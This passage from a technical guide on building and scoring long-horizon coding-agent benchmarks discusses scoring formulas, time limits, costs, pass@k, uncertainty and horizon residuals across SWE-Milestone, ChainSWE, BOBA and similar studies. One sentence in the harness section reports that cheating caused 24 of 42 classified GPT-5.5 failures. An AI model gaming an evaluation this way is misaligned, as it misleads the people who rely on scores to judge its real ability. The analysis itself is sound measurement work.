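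Weighted criteria let a builder make the most important parts of the work count more. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds up weighted rubric items but gives a solution zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. This resembles code review, where a reviewer can reject a change for a security hole even if the rest is good. The weights and blocking criteria are judgements, so a builder should set both before seeing any model's results.

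### SWE-Milestone's formula

Deng and colleagues wanted a score that would give partial credit for new features and also penalise damage to old ones. For each milestone they calculate:

recall = fixed / required

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here *required* is the number of fail-to-pass tests, *fixed* is how many of those the agent made pass, and *broken* is how many pass-to-pass tests its changes made fail. The added 1s prevent division by zero when the agent changes nothing. The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so perfect recall can't make up for very poor precision.

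Suppose a milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, about the averages in SWE-Milestone. An agent fixes 12 of the 17 and breaks 8 of the 6,218. Its recall is 12/17, or 0.71. Its precision is 13/21, or 0.62, and its score is 0.66. The table compares this run with others on the same milestone.

| Fixed | Broken | Share of all tests passed | Recall | Precision | Score | Resolved |
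|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.73% | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 12 | 0 | 99.92% | 0.71 | 1 | 0.83 | No |
| 12 | 8 | 99.79% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 | No |
| 17 | 18 | 99.71% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No |
| 12 | 200 | 96.71% | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.11 | No |
| 17 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The share of all tests passed is useless here, because an agent that does nothing gets 99.73%, slightly more than one that completes the whole feature but breaks 18 old tests. The 8 broken tests in the worked example are only 0.13% of the old ones, but they lower the score from 0.83 to 0.66 because the formula compares them with the 12 tests the agent fixed. This is sensible, because having six thousand tests in a project doesn't make it acceptable to break eight of them.

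The formula still gives the third and fourth runs nearly the same score, although one agent left the feature unfinished and the other finished it but did more damage. Readers need recall and precision reported separately to tell these runs apart.

It also counts failing tests rather than faults. One wrong line in a function that 200 tests call would produce the fifth run's result, while a bug that deletes users' data might break a single test and leave the score at 0.80. How much the same damage lowers the score also depends on how many new tests the milestone has. Breaking 8 old tests while fixing all 17 new ones gives a score of 0.82. If the milestone had only one new test, as is typical of the project Dubbo, fixing it and breaking the same 8 would give 0.33.

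Averaging also affects how much each milestone counts. Deng and colleagues average the milestones within each project, then give the seven project averages equal weight. A milestone in the shortest sequence, which has 9, therefore counts about two and a half times as much as one in the longest, which has 23.

Different models come first under this score and the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness had the highest score, 38.0%, but fully resolved only 8.5% of milestones. Gemini 3 Pro ranked seventh of the 15 configurations by score, with 24.3%, and first by milestones resolved, with 13.4%. The gap in resolved milestones is about five out of 98, so the reversal could be luck, but it is still a good reason to publish both figures.

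### The harness and the time limit

A score also depends on how much work the agent was able to do. In SWE-Marathon, the median run used 7.6 million tokens, the mean was 27.2 million, and the longest run used 877.4 million. Desai and colleagues found that the models wrote only about 0.5% of these tokens. Most of the rest was material such as instructions and earlier command output, which the harness resends with every call to the model.

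Token use therefore varies greatly between harnesses, even with the same model. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. For Claude Opus 4.7, the medians were 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. Some of the difference for GPT-5.5 may come from cheating, since cheating runs tend to be short and cheating accounted for 24 of the 42 failures that Desai and colleagues classified for that model in Terminus 2.

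Runs that used more tokens were not more successful. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use and found that the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, while the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. This doesn't show that a smaller token budget would be harmless, because an agent that is stuck keeps using tokens, so high token use can be a result of failure rather than its cause.

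Deliberately varying the budget is more informative. Cole and colleagues ran six models at time limits ranging from 1/128 of each task's allowance to the full 4 to 18 hours. Every model scored higher with more time, but their ranking changed. GPT-6 Astra did better at short limits and when token counts were equal, while Claude Fable 5.2 did best at the full limit. A leaderboard with a single limit would have shown only one of these results.

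A short time limit can also make a slow harness look like a bad one. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. With the usual limit, GPT 5.4's score differed by 20 percentage points between harnesses. A longer limit closed that gap and cut the gap for GPT 5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Someone waiting for an answer would care about the extra time, though someone who leaves an agent working overnight may not.

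However, more time doesn't always help. On SWE-Milestone, OpenHands lets an agent take up to 3,000 turns per milestone and restarts interrupted sessions automatically. GPT 5.3-Codex averaged 18.75 hours per project in OpenHands and 8.23 hours in Codex, but scored about two points lower in OpenHands.

Builders also disagree about whether to tell the agent its time limit. Agents know their limit in FrontierSWE but not in SWE-Marathon. An agent with two hours should plan differently from one with ten, and an engineer would normally know the deadline. In OWE-Bench, the Claude models tended to stop after using about the same share of their time limit, however long it was, and the limit could affect the quality of the work even when an agent never reached it. If agents aren't told the limit, their scores also depend on how well they guess it.

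Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired tasks that had too little time or memory by allowing at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need. A builder can start from this rule to catch impossible limits, but the time limit should be higher because writing a solution takes far longer than replaying a finished one. A better check is to give a few agents twice the planned time. If their scores rise sharply, the benchmark is measuring speed as well as ability, and the builder should either raise the limit or report this.

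### What a full evaluation costs

The cost of running a benchmark depends at least as much on the model as on the tasks. The table uses the OWE-Bench figures for model fees per attempt. A full evaluation makes eight attempts at each of the 26 tasks, or 208 in total. The totals in the table are calculated from the averages.

| Model | Score | Fee per attempt | Fees for a full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
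| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | $105.08 | about $21,900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | $234.63 | about $48,800 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | $52.12 | about $10,800 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4% | $1.37 | about $285 |

On FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points less than GPT-6 Astra for under a quarter of the price. Cognition plots scores against the average cost of a run so that people choosing a model to buy can see such differences. Prices change, so benchmark builders should publish token counts too.

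SWE-Milestone is much cheaper, at around $500 for Claude Opus 4.5, but that pays for only one run through each of the seven projects. A single SWE-Marathon run can cost hundreds of dollars, and Desai and colleagues consider the benchmark suitable for occasional tests of frontier models but not for checking every change during development. A builder with a limited budget has to choose between more tasks and more attempts at each task.

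### One attempt or several

Most leaderboards report pass@1, the average chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds. With exactly four runs per task, pass@4 is simply the share of tasks with a success. If there are more, say *n* runs with *c* successes, the standard estimate for *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose one run in five succeeds. Of the five possible sets of four runs, four contain the success, so pass@4 is 0.8, while pass@1 is 0.2.

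On Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 18.5% and a pass@4 of 31.9%. It can therefore solve nearly a third of the tasks when given four attempts, but a user benefits from the extra attempts only if something identifies the successful one. Cole and colleagues found that, for the seven strongest models on OWE-Bench, taking the best of eight attempts on each task, as judged by the hidden grader, raised the average by 14 to 18 points. When the agent had to choose using its own development scores, the gain was only about half as large. Pass@4 is therefore a reasonable measure of what a model might do with a good checker, and pass@1 of what a user gets by asking once.

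Comparing the two results also shows how similar repeated runs on the same task are. If every Multi-step SWE task had the same 18.5% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 56% of them instead of 31.9%. Evidently the model solves some tasks fairly often and others never. If success rates follow a beta distribution across tasks, which is a common assumption, the two results imply a correlation of about 0.55 between runs on the same task. Repeated runs therefore provide much less information than the same number of independent runs would.

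### How uncertain the score is

SWE-Marathon's best result, 26%, comes from five runs on each of 20 tasks. If all 100 runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.26 × 0.74 / 100), or 4.4 percentage points. Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars this way. But this ignores the correlation between runs on the same task. With *n* tasks, *k* runs per task and a correlation of ρ, the standard error is

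√( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*nk*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) )

where *p* is the score. If ρ is 0.6, close to the estimate for Multi-step SWE, the last factor is 3.4 and the standard error rises to 8.1 points. A 95% interval then runs from about 10% to 42%, instead of 17% to 35%.

The table shows how the standard error changes with the number of tasks or runs when the score and correlation stay the same.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
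|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 9.8 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 8.1 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 7.8 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.4 points |

Doubling the runs per task from five to ten hardly reduces the standard error, which would still be 7.6 points with unlimited runs on these 20 tasks. Doubling the tasks instead requires the same total number of runs and lowers it to 5.7 points. The same applies to checks within a task. ViBench has 544 test plans, but its sample size for judging how a model would do on other products is closer to 17.

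Writing 20 more tasks would cost at least $80,000, based on the earlier estimate of $4,000 or more for each FrontierCode task. But the builder pays this only once and every later evaluation benefits, whereas extra runs must be paid for again with each model.

A few repeated runs per task are still useful, because one run can't distinguish a task the agent always solves from one it solves half the time. More runs also help if the only question is how an agent does on these 20 tasks, for example because a company chose them to match its own work. Differences between tasks then no longer add to the standard error, which is about 2.8 points with five runs per task.

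A builder can estimate the uncertainty without assuming a value for ρ by resampling the results. A program randomly draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, allowing repeats. It resamples each drawn task's runs in the same way, then calculates the average score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives the interval. Cole and colleagues did this for OWE-Bench and found that the intervals differed by at most 0.3 points from those of a simpler calculation that uses only each task's average, because scores varied far more between tasks than between runs of the same task. Even with 208 runs, the interval for Claude Fable 5.2's score of 54.6% extends from 46.2% to 63.0%.

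Comparisons between two models are usually more precise than this suggests, as long as both attempted the same tasks. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and a hard task tends to lower both scores. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's interval, 36.5% to 51.9%, overlaps with Fable 5.2's. But when Cole and colleagues calculated the difference on each task first, Fable 5.2's lead of 10.4 points had an interval of 3.7 to 17.1, which excludes zero.

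Many published leads are much smaller. On Multi-step SWE, the best model solved 18.5% and the runner-up 17.8%. With 276 runs each, that is a difference of two runs.

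## Telling long-horizon failure from the accumulation of ordinary errors

An agent with an 80% chance of making each of four independent repairs will complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A score of 41% on the combined task is therefore not evidence that the agent handles long tasks poorly. Peng and colleagues use this calculation as a null model, which gives the score to expect if doing the repairs in one run makes none of them harder.

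If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, something else is going wrong. Its early edits may have damaged the code, old command output may be distracting the model, or the agent may have lost track of the goal. The repairs in the long task may also be harder than those used to measure the 80% success rate, so a fair comparison has to use the same repairs in both measurements.

### The horizon residual

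To make the prediction, a builder runs the agent on each stage separately, starting from a checkpoint where the earlier stages are already complete, and multiplies the success rates. Peng and colleagues call the result the product baseline. They then compare it with the agent's success on the whole task:

horizon residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it repaired an early mistake.

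If the grader also checks each stage during the long run, the residual splits into one term per stage:

horizon residual = ln(*q*₁ / *r*₁) + ln(*q*₂ / *r*₂) + …

Each *q* is the success rate from a checkpoint, and each *r* is the success rate at the same stage among long runs that have passed everything so far. If the four terms were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the third repair would account for the largest share of the shortfall, with its success rate falling from 80% to about 44%. The cause could still lie earlier, since a bad decision in the first repair may pass that repair's tests and cause a failure only in the third.

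The later terms also rest on very little data. With those rates, only about 7 of 50 long runs would reach the fourth repair.

The whole residual is imprecise too. If *m* is the number of runs at each stage, *m*₀ the number of long runs and *P* their success rate, its variance is roughly

Σ (1 − *q*) / (*mq*) + (1 − *P*) / (*m*₀*P*)

With 50 runs per stage and 50 long runs, the four stages contribute 0.02 to the variance and the long runs contribute 0.18. The 95% interval extends from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent's success rate could be anywhere from just over half to a tenth of the predicted rate. Adding more long runs narrows the interval most, and a total of 200 would narrow it to between 0.9 and 1.9. Because the formula assumes independent results, Peng and colleagues regard it as a planning aid and recommend resampling whole tasks for the published interval. If no long run succeeds,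 the residual is infinite and is little use for measuring the size of the problem.

The residual also depends on how the builder divides the task into stages. If the first two repairs interfere with each other and the builder counts them as one stage, the interference lowers that stage's measured success and no longer adds to the residual. If the whole task is one stage, the prediction equals the observation and the residual is zero. Peng and colleagues therefore advise builders to publish their stages, try several reasonable divisions, and draw a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

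Budgets also need to be comparable. Four separate two-hour runs give the agent eight hours in total, so a two-hour limit on the combined task could produce a shortfall by itself.

### Why average success rates mislead

Multi-step SWE shows how multiplying the wrong rates can give a misleading prediction. Based on Claude Opus 5.5's average success rate per step, we would expect it to solve about 1% of the tasks, but it solved 18.5%. The residual would be about −3, which would wrongly suggest that the agent is about twenty times better at long tasks than expected from its performance on individual steps.

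Peng and colleagues multiply the stage pass rates within each task before averaging the predictions across tasks, because averaging first can make the predicted completion rate too low. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks of four stages each, and passes 95% of the stages in one and 30% in the other. It should complete the first task 81% of the time and the second 1% of the time, or 41% on average. Multiplying its average stage pass rate of 62.5% over four stages predicts only 15%. If the agent actually completed 15% of such tasks, that prediction would hide the shortfall from 41%.

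In Multi-step SWE, an agent's success on a step also depends on whether it passed the previous one. Zeng and colleagues found that, across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. This dependence accounts for part of the clustering. The models passed about 35% of steps on average, so if steps were independent, they would solve fewer than one task in 5,000. Using 40.7%, their pass rate in the first fifth of a task, for the first step and 70.2% for every later step raises the prediction to about 3%. Their average solve rate was 8.7%, so differences between tasks and between models must explain much of the remaining gap.

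The gap between 70.2% and 14.1% doesn't prove that one failure causes the next. On a hard task, most steps will fail whatever happened before. Most graders also retest earlier behaviour, so one unrepaired fault can fail several steps. Separating these explanations would require also running each step from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work. Until then, nobody can calculate a horizon residual for the benchmark, because the step results come from the same long runs they would be used to predict.

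### SWE-Milestone in isolated and continuous evaluation

Deng and colleagues evaluated agents in both isolated and continuous settings, and scores fell from above 80% in the isolated setting to at most 38.03% in the continuous one. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

The arithmetic behind the 41% doesn't explain this gap. Both figures are averages over single milestones, so neither depends on an agent passing several in a row. If earlier mistakes had no effect on later work, the two averages should be about equal. The scores also include partial credit, so they aren't success rates, and multiplying them wouldn't predict the result for a whole sequence.

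Deng and colleagues looked separately at recall, the share of required new tests that pass, and precision, which falls when old tests break. Cumulative recall grew almost linearly over the sequence, so agents kept delivering new features at a fairly steady rate, but precision levelled off for every model. The researchers conclude that agents struggle mainly to protect existing behaviour.

Precision could level off even if the agent never became more careless. A test that breaks at the third milestone and stays broken appears to count against the agent at every later one. If an agent fixed 12 of 17 required tests at each milestone, broke two more old tests each time, and repaired none, its precision would fall from 0.87 at the first milestone to 0.39 at the tenth, and its score from 0.78 to 0.51, even though it made new mistakes at a constant rate. Failing to repair broken tests over ten milestones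 is still a weakness, and a benchmark of single tasks wouldn't detect it.

The failures of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code fit this account. Deng and colleagues followed each broken test through the rest of the sequence and found that inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the later problems. A reviewing model attributed about 57% of these events to logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing but wrote faulty code, and the rest to missing components and needless edits.

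The two kinds of evaluation differ in the length of the conversation as well as the state of the code. During a continuous run, the agent keeps one conversation for the whole sequence, and the harness summarises the older parts when the conversation no longer fits in the context window. SWE-Milestone's main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of damaged code from the effect of a long conversation.

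### ChainSWE in isolated and continuous evaluation

ChainSWE separates the two better because, in its basic continuous mode, the agent starts a new conversation for each issue and inherits only the code. Jin and colleagues found that average success per issue fell from 58.9% to 36.5%, a much larger drop than in the share of chains fully solved. The table gives success by position in the 97 chains of three issues, averaged across models. Its last row covers all 100 chains.

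| | Isolated | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| First issue | 55.4% | 55.8% |
| Second issue | 62.8% | 34.9% |
| Third issue | 64.9% | 21.9% |
| Every issue in the chain | 20.0% | 17.0% |

The horizon residual can be estimated from the last row alone. In 20.0% of chains, the agent solved every issue when it started each one from correct code. This prediction is made within each chain, so it requires no multiplication. In continuous evaluation, agents completed 17.0% of chains, about 15% fewer than predicted, which gives a residual of ln(20.0 / 17.0), or 0.16. For any single configuration, a gap of three chains in a hundred could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 with summarisation completed more chains in continuous evaluation than predicted, 25 against 23.

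The residual is small partly because a chain counts as failed once the agent fails one issue, so any harm the failure does to later issues can't lower the share of complete chains further. The per-issue average does include that harm.

In isolated evaluation, agents solved the third issue in 64.9% of chains and solved every issue in 20.0%, so in about 45% they solved the third issue after missing an earlier one. In continuous evaluation, this happened in about 5% of chains. Agents that had solved every earlier issue did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code, but agents that had missed one rarely solved the third issue on their own code.

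Successes cluster within chains in continuous evaluation but hardly do in isolated evaluation. Differences in difficulty can't explain this contrast, because both evaluations use the same issues. In isolated evaluation, the success rate is 58.9% per issue, so if successes were independent, 20.4% of three-issue chains would be completed, which is almost exactly the actual figure. In continuous evaluation, the rate is 36.5% per issue, so 4.9% of chains would be completed, but the actual figure is 17.0%.

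Jin and colleagues also traced individual failures in the configuration that keeps the raw history within each issue. Of 663 failures on second and third issues, 318 (48%) were on issues that the same model had solved when starting from correct code. They attribute these failures to the agent's earlier edits, but some must be due to chance. An agent that solves an issue half the time will pass a first run and fail a second in a quarter of cases, even if both start from identical code. The first issue in each chain could serve as a control, since both modes start from the same code there.

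Some failures may also count twice. The builders of the source datasets recorded each issue's pass-to-pass tests with the earlier fixes in place, so the list for a later issue can include tests that the agent has already failed. In 40% of the 318 cases, the later issue failed because a pass-to-pass test broke.

### How the clean starts affect the comparison

ChainSWE's selection of chains probably widens the gap between clean-state and continuous runs. Jin and colleagues removed chains that were too hard for Qwen3.7-Max, because an issue that no agent can solve can't show the effect of inherited code. But they judged difficulty only from clean states, where the code contains the correct earlier fixes, and not in continuous runs. The filter therefore favours issues that are easy to solve from the developers' code. As with tasks rejected for being too easy, publishing the results for the rejected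 chains would show how much the filter matters.

Clean states also give the agent clues. Before each isolated run, Jin and colleagues applied the reference fixes and tests for all the earlier issues, so the agent could read how the developers had solved related problems, what names they had used and which behaviour they had tested. Isolated success rose from 55.4% on first issues to 64.9% on third issues. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that later issues are no harder, but the clues in the code could produce the same rise.

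SWE-Milestone has the same problem, because the reference code an agent starts from is already organised the way the hidden tests require. Some of the gap may therefore come from not having the developers' design rather than from building on a bad one.

### Broken code and agent-written code

The best way to separate these explanations is to start the agent from working code that it wrote itself. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) did this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. They gave agents the same later request on three kinds of code: the developers' own code, agent-written code that had passed all its hidden tests, and agent-written code with a failure the agent hadn't been told about. Each request began a new conversation.

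Agents succeeded nearly as often on working agent-written code as on the developers' code, with a difference of no more than 4 percentage points for any model. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 95.9% of the time on the agent-written code and 96.5% on the developers'. On broken code, agents failed 9 to 19 points more often than on the developers' code. Cuadron and Gupta counted only failures of the new request's own tests, which avoids most of the double counting that may affect ChainSWE. The agent-written code may still have resembled the developers' code more than agent-written code usually does, because agents had to retry each earlier request until it passed tests taken from the real project.

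After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The average share of complete chains rose from 51% to 59%, and a repaired mistake no longer hurt later requests. Because they changed one thing at a time, this is stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of runs that happened to go well or badly.

Their results also provide a longer test of the null model. Agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, so the null model predicts that they would complete 20 in a row about 36% of the time. They completed 39% of chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier test. This suggests that ordinary errors explain nearly all the difficulty, but the prediction is based on an average success rate, and success clusters by chain. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same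 16% of chains, and none completed another 16%. Calculating the prediction within each chain would raise it and might reveal a shortfall.

The 51% of chains that count as complete include those where the agent broke something and repaired it before the end. The product baseline is calculated as if a failed stage stays failed, so it is a poor prediction of a success rate based only on the final code.

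*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) likewise finds that the added difficulty comes from inherited test failures rather than from agent-written code as such. In one example, an agent solved a later task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it extended a defect it had introduced earlier and failed.

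*SWE-Residual* (2026) gave five frontier agents 198 tasks that another agent had partly completed, and they succeeded substantially less often than when they started from scratch. When they failed, they tended to rely on the inherited work to judge what remained, without checking it against the original request. The agents had not done the earlier work, so a long conversation of their own can't have caused the drop.

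### Errors in the conversation

A model can become less accurate over a long conversation even when there is no code to damage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

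Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors did not automatically make later turns wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate because the conversation was long. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell in the large models too, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Because they set the error rate and always measured the same turn, the experiment shows that the errors caused this decline.

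The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It may therefore matter less for current coding agents, most of which use reasoning models. Coding agents can also run tests and find their mistakes, which the models in this task could not do.

ChainSWE's results show little sign that old conversations do much harm. Keeping the conversation from one issue to the next hardly changed average success per issue, and GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. Errors in the old conversation might still have done harm, but useful information in it might have offset that harm.

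### Summarised conversations

In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues found that 8.9% of runs passed when the Terminus 2 harness did not summarise the conversation, but none of the 71 runs passed when it did. If each of those 71 runs had also had an 8.9% chance of passing, all of them would fail only about once in 750 times, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The comparison still doesn't show that summaries cause failure. The harness summarises only very long conversations, and an agent that is stuck on a hard task is more likely to produce one. The models also had different context limits, about 200,000 tokens for MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 and a million for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models with smaller limits, which tend to be weaker, would have needed summaries sooner.

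ChainSWE provides a fairer comparison because Jin and colleagues ran the same models on the same chains with and without summarisation. In continuous evaluation, summarisation lowered average success per issue from 40.8% to 37.6% but slightly raised the share of complete chains, from 17.0% to 18.7%, so the results don't show a clear overall effect.

A benchmark builder could test whether summarising the conversation causes failures by saving a run just before its first summary and continuing it several times from that point. Half of the continuations would get the summary and the other half the full conversation, with the same code and the same remaining budget. The builder would have to trigger the summary before the context window fills, so that the runs with the full conversation have room to continue. If the summarised half failed more often, neither the difficulty of the task nor the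 agent's earlier mistakes could explain the difference.

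## Judging whether a score reflects system-level reasoning or local fixes

A horizon residual of zero means that long runs succeeded as often as expected from the results on their separate stages. But if every stage was a local fix, the agent may never have had to reason about the system as a whole. Whether a score reflects such reasoning depends on what the tasks require and which shortcuts the graders reject.

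### A working definition

A task needs system-level reasoning when the correct edit depends on facts about other components or earlier design choices that the agent cannot learn from the code it is editing.

Suppose an agent has to add a 30-second time limit to a function that downloads invoices. If a comment in that function gives the unit as seconds, the agent can write `30` without looking anywhere else. If the function passes the number to a networking module that counts in milliseconds, the agent still edits only one line, but it has to read that module to learn that the right value is `30000`.

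Earlier design choices can matter in the same way. Suppose the agent chose a number format that can't store every price exactly, and a customer now reports an invoice that is one cent off. Rounding that total again would correct the invoice, but changing how the whole program stores money is better because other totals will have the same fault.

A task can require system-level reasoning while its tests still accept a local fix. For example, if the hidden test replaces the networking module with a dummy that ignores the unit, the test accepts `30` whatever unit the real module expects. A score is therefore evidence of system-level reasoning only if the tasks require it and the graders reject edits made without it.

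A builder can screen for local tasks by giving a model only the instruction and the functions that the reference solution edits. If the model's patch passes, the task probably didn't need anything else. The first SWE-bench experiments used a similar setup, with the full text of the edited files in the prompt. A failure is little evidence that the task needs more context, since the model may be too weak. The model may also pass by remembering a well-known codebase, so the builder should disguise the names in the code first.

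### Why size is weak evidence

Benchmark builders often cite the size of the reference solution or the length of the runs as signs that their tasks require more than local fixes, but neither measure shows which parts of the code the agent has to examine. Peng and colleagues point out that one shell command can modify hundreds of files, while a hard-to-find fault can take many turns.

Patch size doesn't track difficulty well. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode is harder for agents than DeepSWE, even though FrontierCode's patches are smaller. Part of the difference comes from FrontierCode's stricter grading.

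Long runs can be largely repetitive. Desai and colleagues counted 877 identical tool calls in a row in one SWE-Marathon run. In the Terminus 2 harness, 32% of all tool calls repeated an earlier call from the same run. In Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues found that the same model's passing and failing runs on the same step were about equally long.

A more useful figure would be the number of places an engineer has to *read* to get the edit right. No log records this directly, so someone would have to work it out for each task.

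### What agents gain from extra information

One way to find out what a benchmark requires is to give agents part of the answer and see how much it helps. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,243 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Pro. They extracted five kinds of information from each task's reference solution and tests, then added one kind at a time to the agent's prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

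| Information added | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 13.3 | 28.4 |
| Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| Lines to edit | 37.1 | 21.6 | 39.0 |
| Functions that the new code should call | 37.7 | 21.2 | 50.0 |
| Chain of calls leading to the edit | 39.8 | 22.6 | 40.9 |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 67.3 | 59.5 | 70.4 |

Agents failed 63% of bug fixes even when they knew exactly which lines to change, so finding the fault was not the main obstacle. Having the fail-to-pass tests helped far more than knowing the lines. With all five kinds of information, agents succeeded at least 97% of the time in every combination of model and benchmark tested.

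These results suggest that the benchmarks mostly reward local work. The chain of calls is the closest of the five to knowledge of how the system fits together, but for bug fixes it helped only 2.7 points more than the lines to edit. For new features, the difference was 1 point. However, agents could look up the calling code themselves in every condition, so a small gain may mean they found it easily, not that they didn't need it.

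In refactoring tasks, by contrast, knowing which functions to call raised success by 21.6 points, twice as much as knowing where to edit. Across all the tasks, about 82% of calls, excluding those to functions built into the language, went to code in the same repository. Refactoring therefore seems to depend more on facts from other components, though only 121 of the tasks were refactoring tasks.

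Information about the code also mattered more once the agent knew what the tests required. GPT-5 solved 56.8% of SWE-bench Pro's Python tasks when it had the fail-to-pass tests and the list of existing tests, and 80.0% when it had the fail-to-pass tests and the lines to edit. With the lines to edit and the chain of calls but no tests, it solved only 34.1%. So the Pro tasks do require some work to find the right code, but vague requirements hide much of it.

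The large gain from the tests has at least two possible causes. The agent can run the tests after each edit and keep patching until they pass. The tests also reveal requirements that the issue left out. Li and colleagues separated the two by replacing the tests with a plain-language summary of what they required, and the gain shrank by only 4%. Learning the missing requirements therefore seems to matter much more than being able to run the tests.

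OpenAI found in its audits that no amount of reasoning about the system would reveal some of those requirements. A low score on a task with such requirements is therefore weak evidence about an agent's system-level reasoning.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Graders can also reward local fixes by accepting patches that a maintainer would reject. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

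Reviewers often disagree, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that an agent whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would merge only about half of the patches that pass. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches and could be off by about 13 points, but even a true baseline of 55% would leave a gap of about 16 points.

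The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't do what the issue asked, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Breaking other code is the clearest sign of a local fix, because the patch's author missed a dependency elsewhere. A quality complaint may only mean that the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's style. METR found that GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, and that most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality. The 24-point gap therefore doesn't measure failures of system-level reasoning, although it does show that the tests leave out much of what maintainers care about.

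METR also cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after review. The maintainers had no automated checks, and the issues were years old. The newest model in the review came out in 2025, so current agents may do better.

### Changes that are too small or too large

A single-task benchmark ends before a poor edit can harm later work. In ChainSWE, agents fix several related issues in the same codebase, and Jin and colleagues describe two ways an earlier patch can harm later fixes. In an *overshoot*, the agent changes files that the fix didn't require, such as the three extra files it rewrote in Amaranth. In an *undershoot*, the agent leaves out supporting changes. In MONAI, for example, it edited only the two files named in the issue.

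An undershoot closely resembles a typical local fix, because the agent repairs the code the issue mentions and misses what depends on it. In cases where Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single shared file, undershoots outnumbered overshoots by about nine to one.

The ratio of undershoots to overshoots is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jin and colleagues define both by comparison with the developers' patch. An agent that finds a smaller correct solution therefore also appears to have changed too little. If most agent patches are smaller than the developers' patches, undershoots would outnumber overshoots even where nothing went wrong later. The analysis lacks a control, which would be the same ratio among earlier patches that caused no trouble.

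Most undershoots probably failed the tests for the earlier issue, so an ordinary single-issue benchmark would have caught them too. Continuous evaluation cut the share of complete chains by only three percentage points, and the drop would have been much larger if agents had often passed an issue's tests while leaving the code unfit for the next issue.

### Programs that lose their structure

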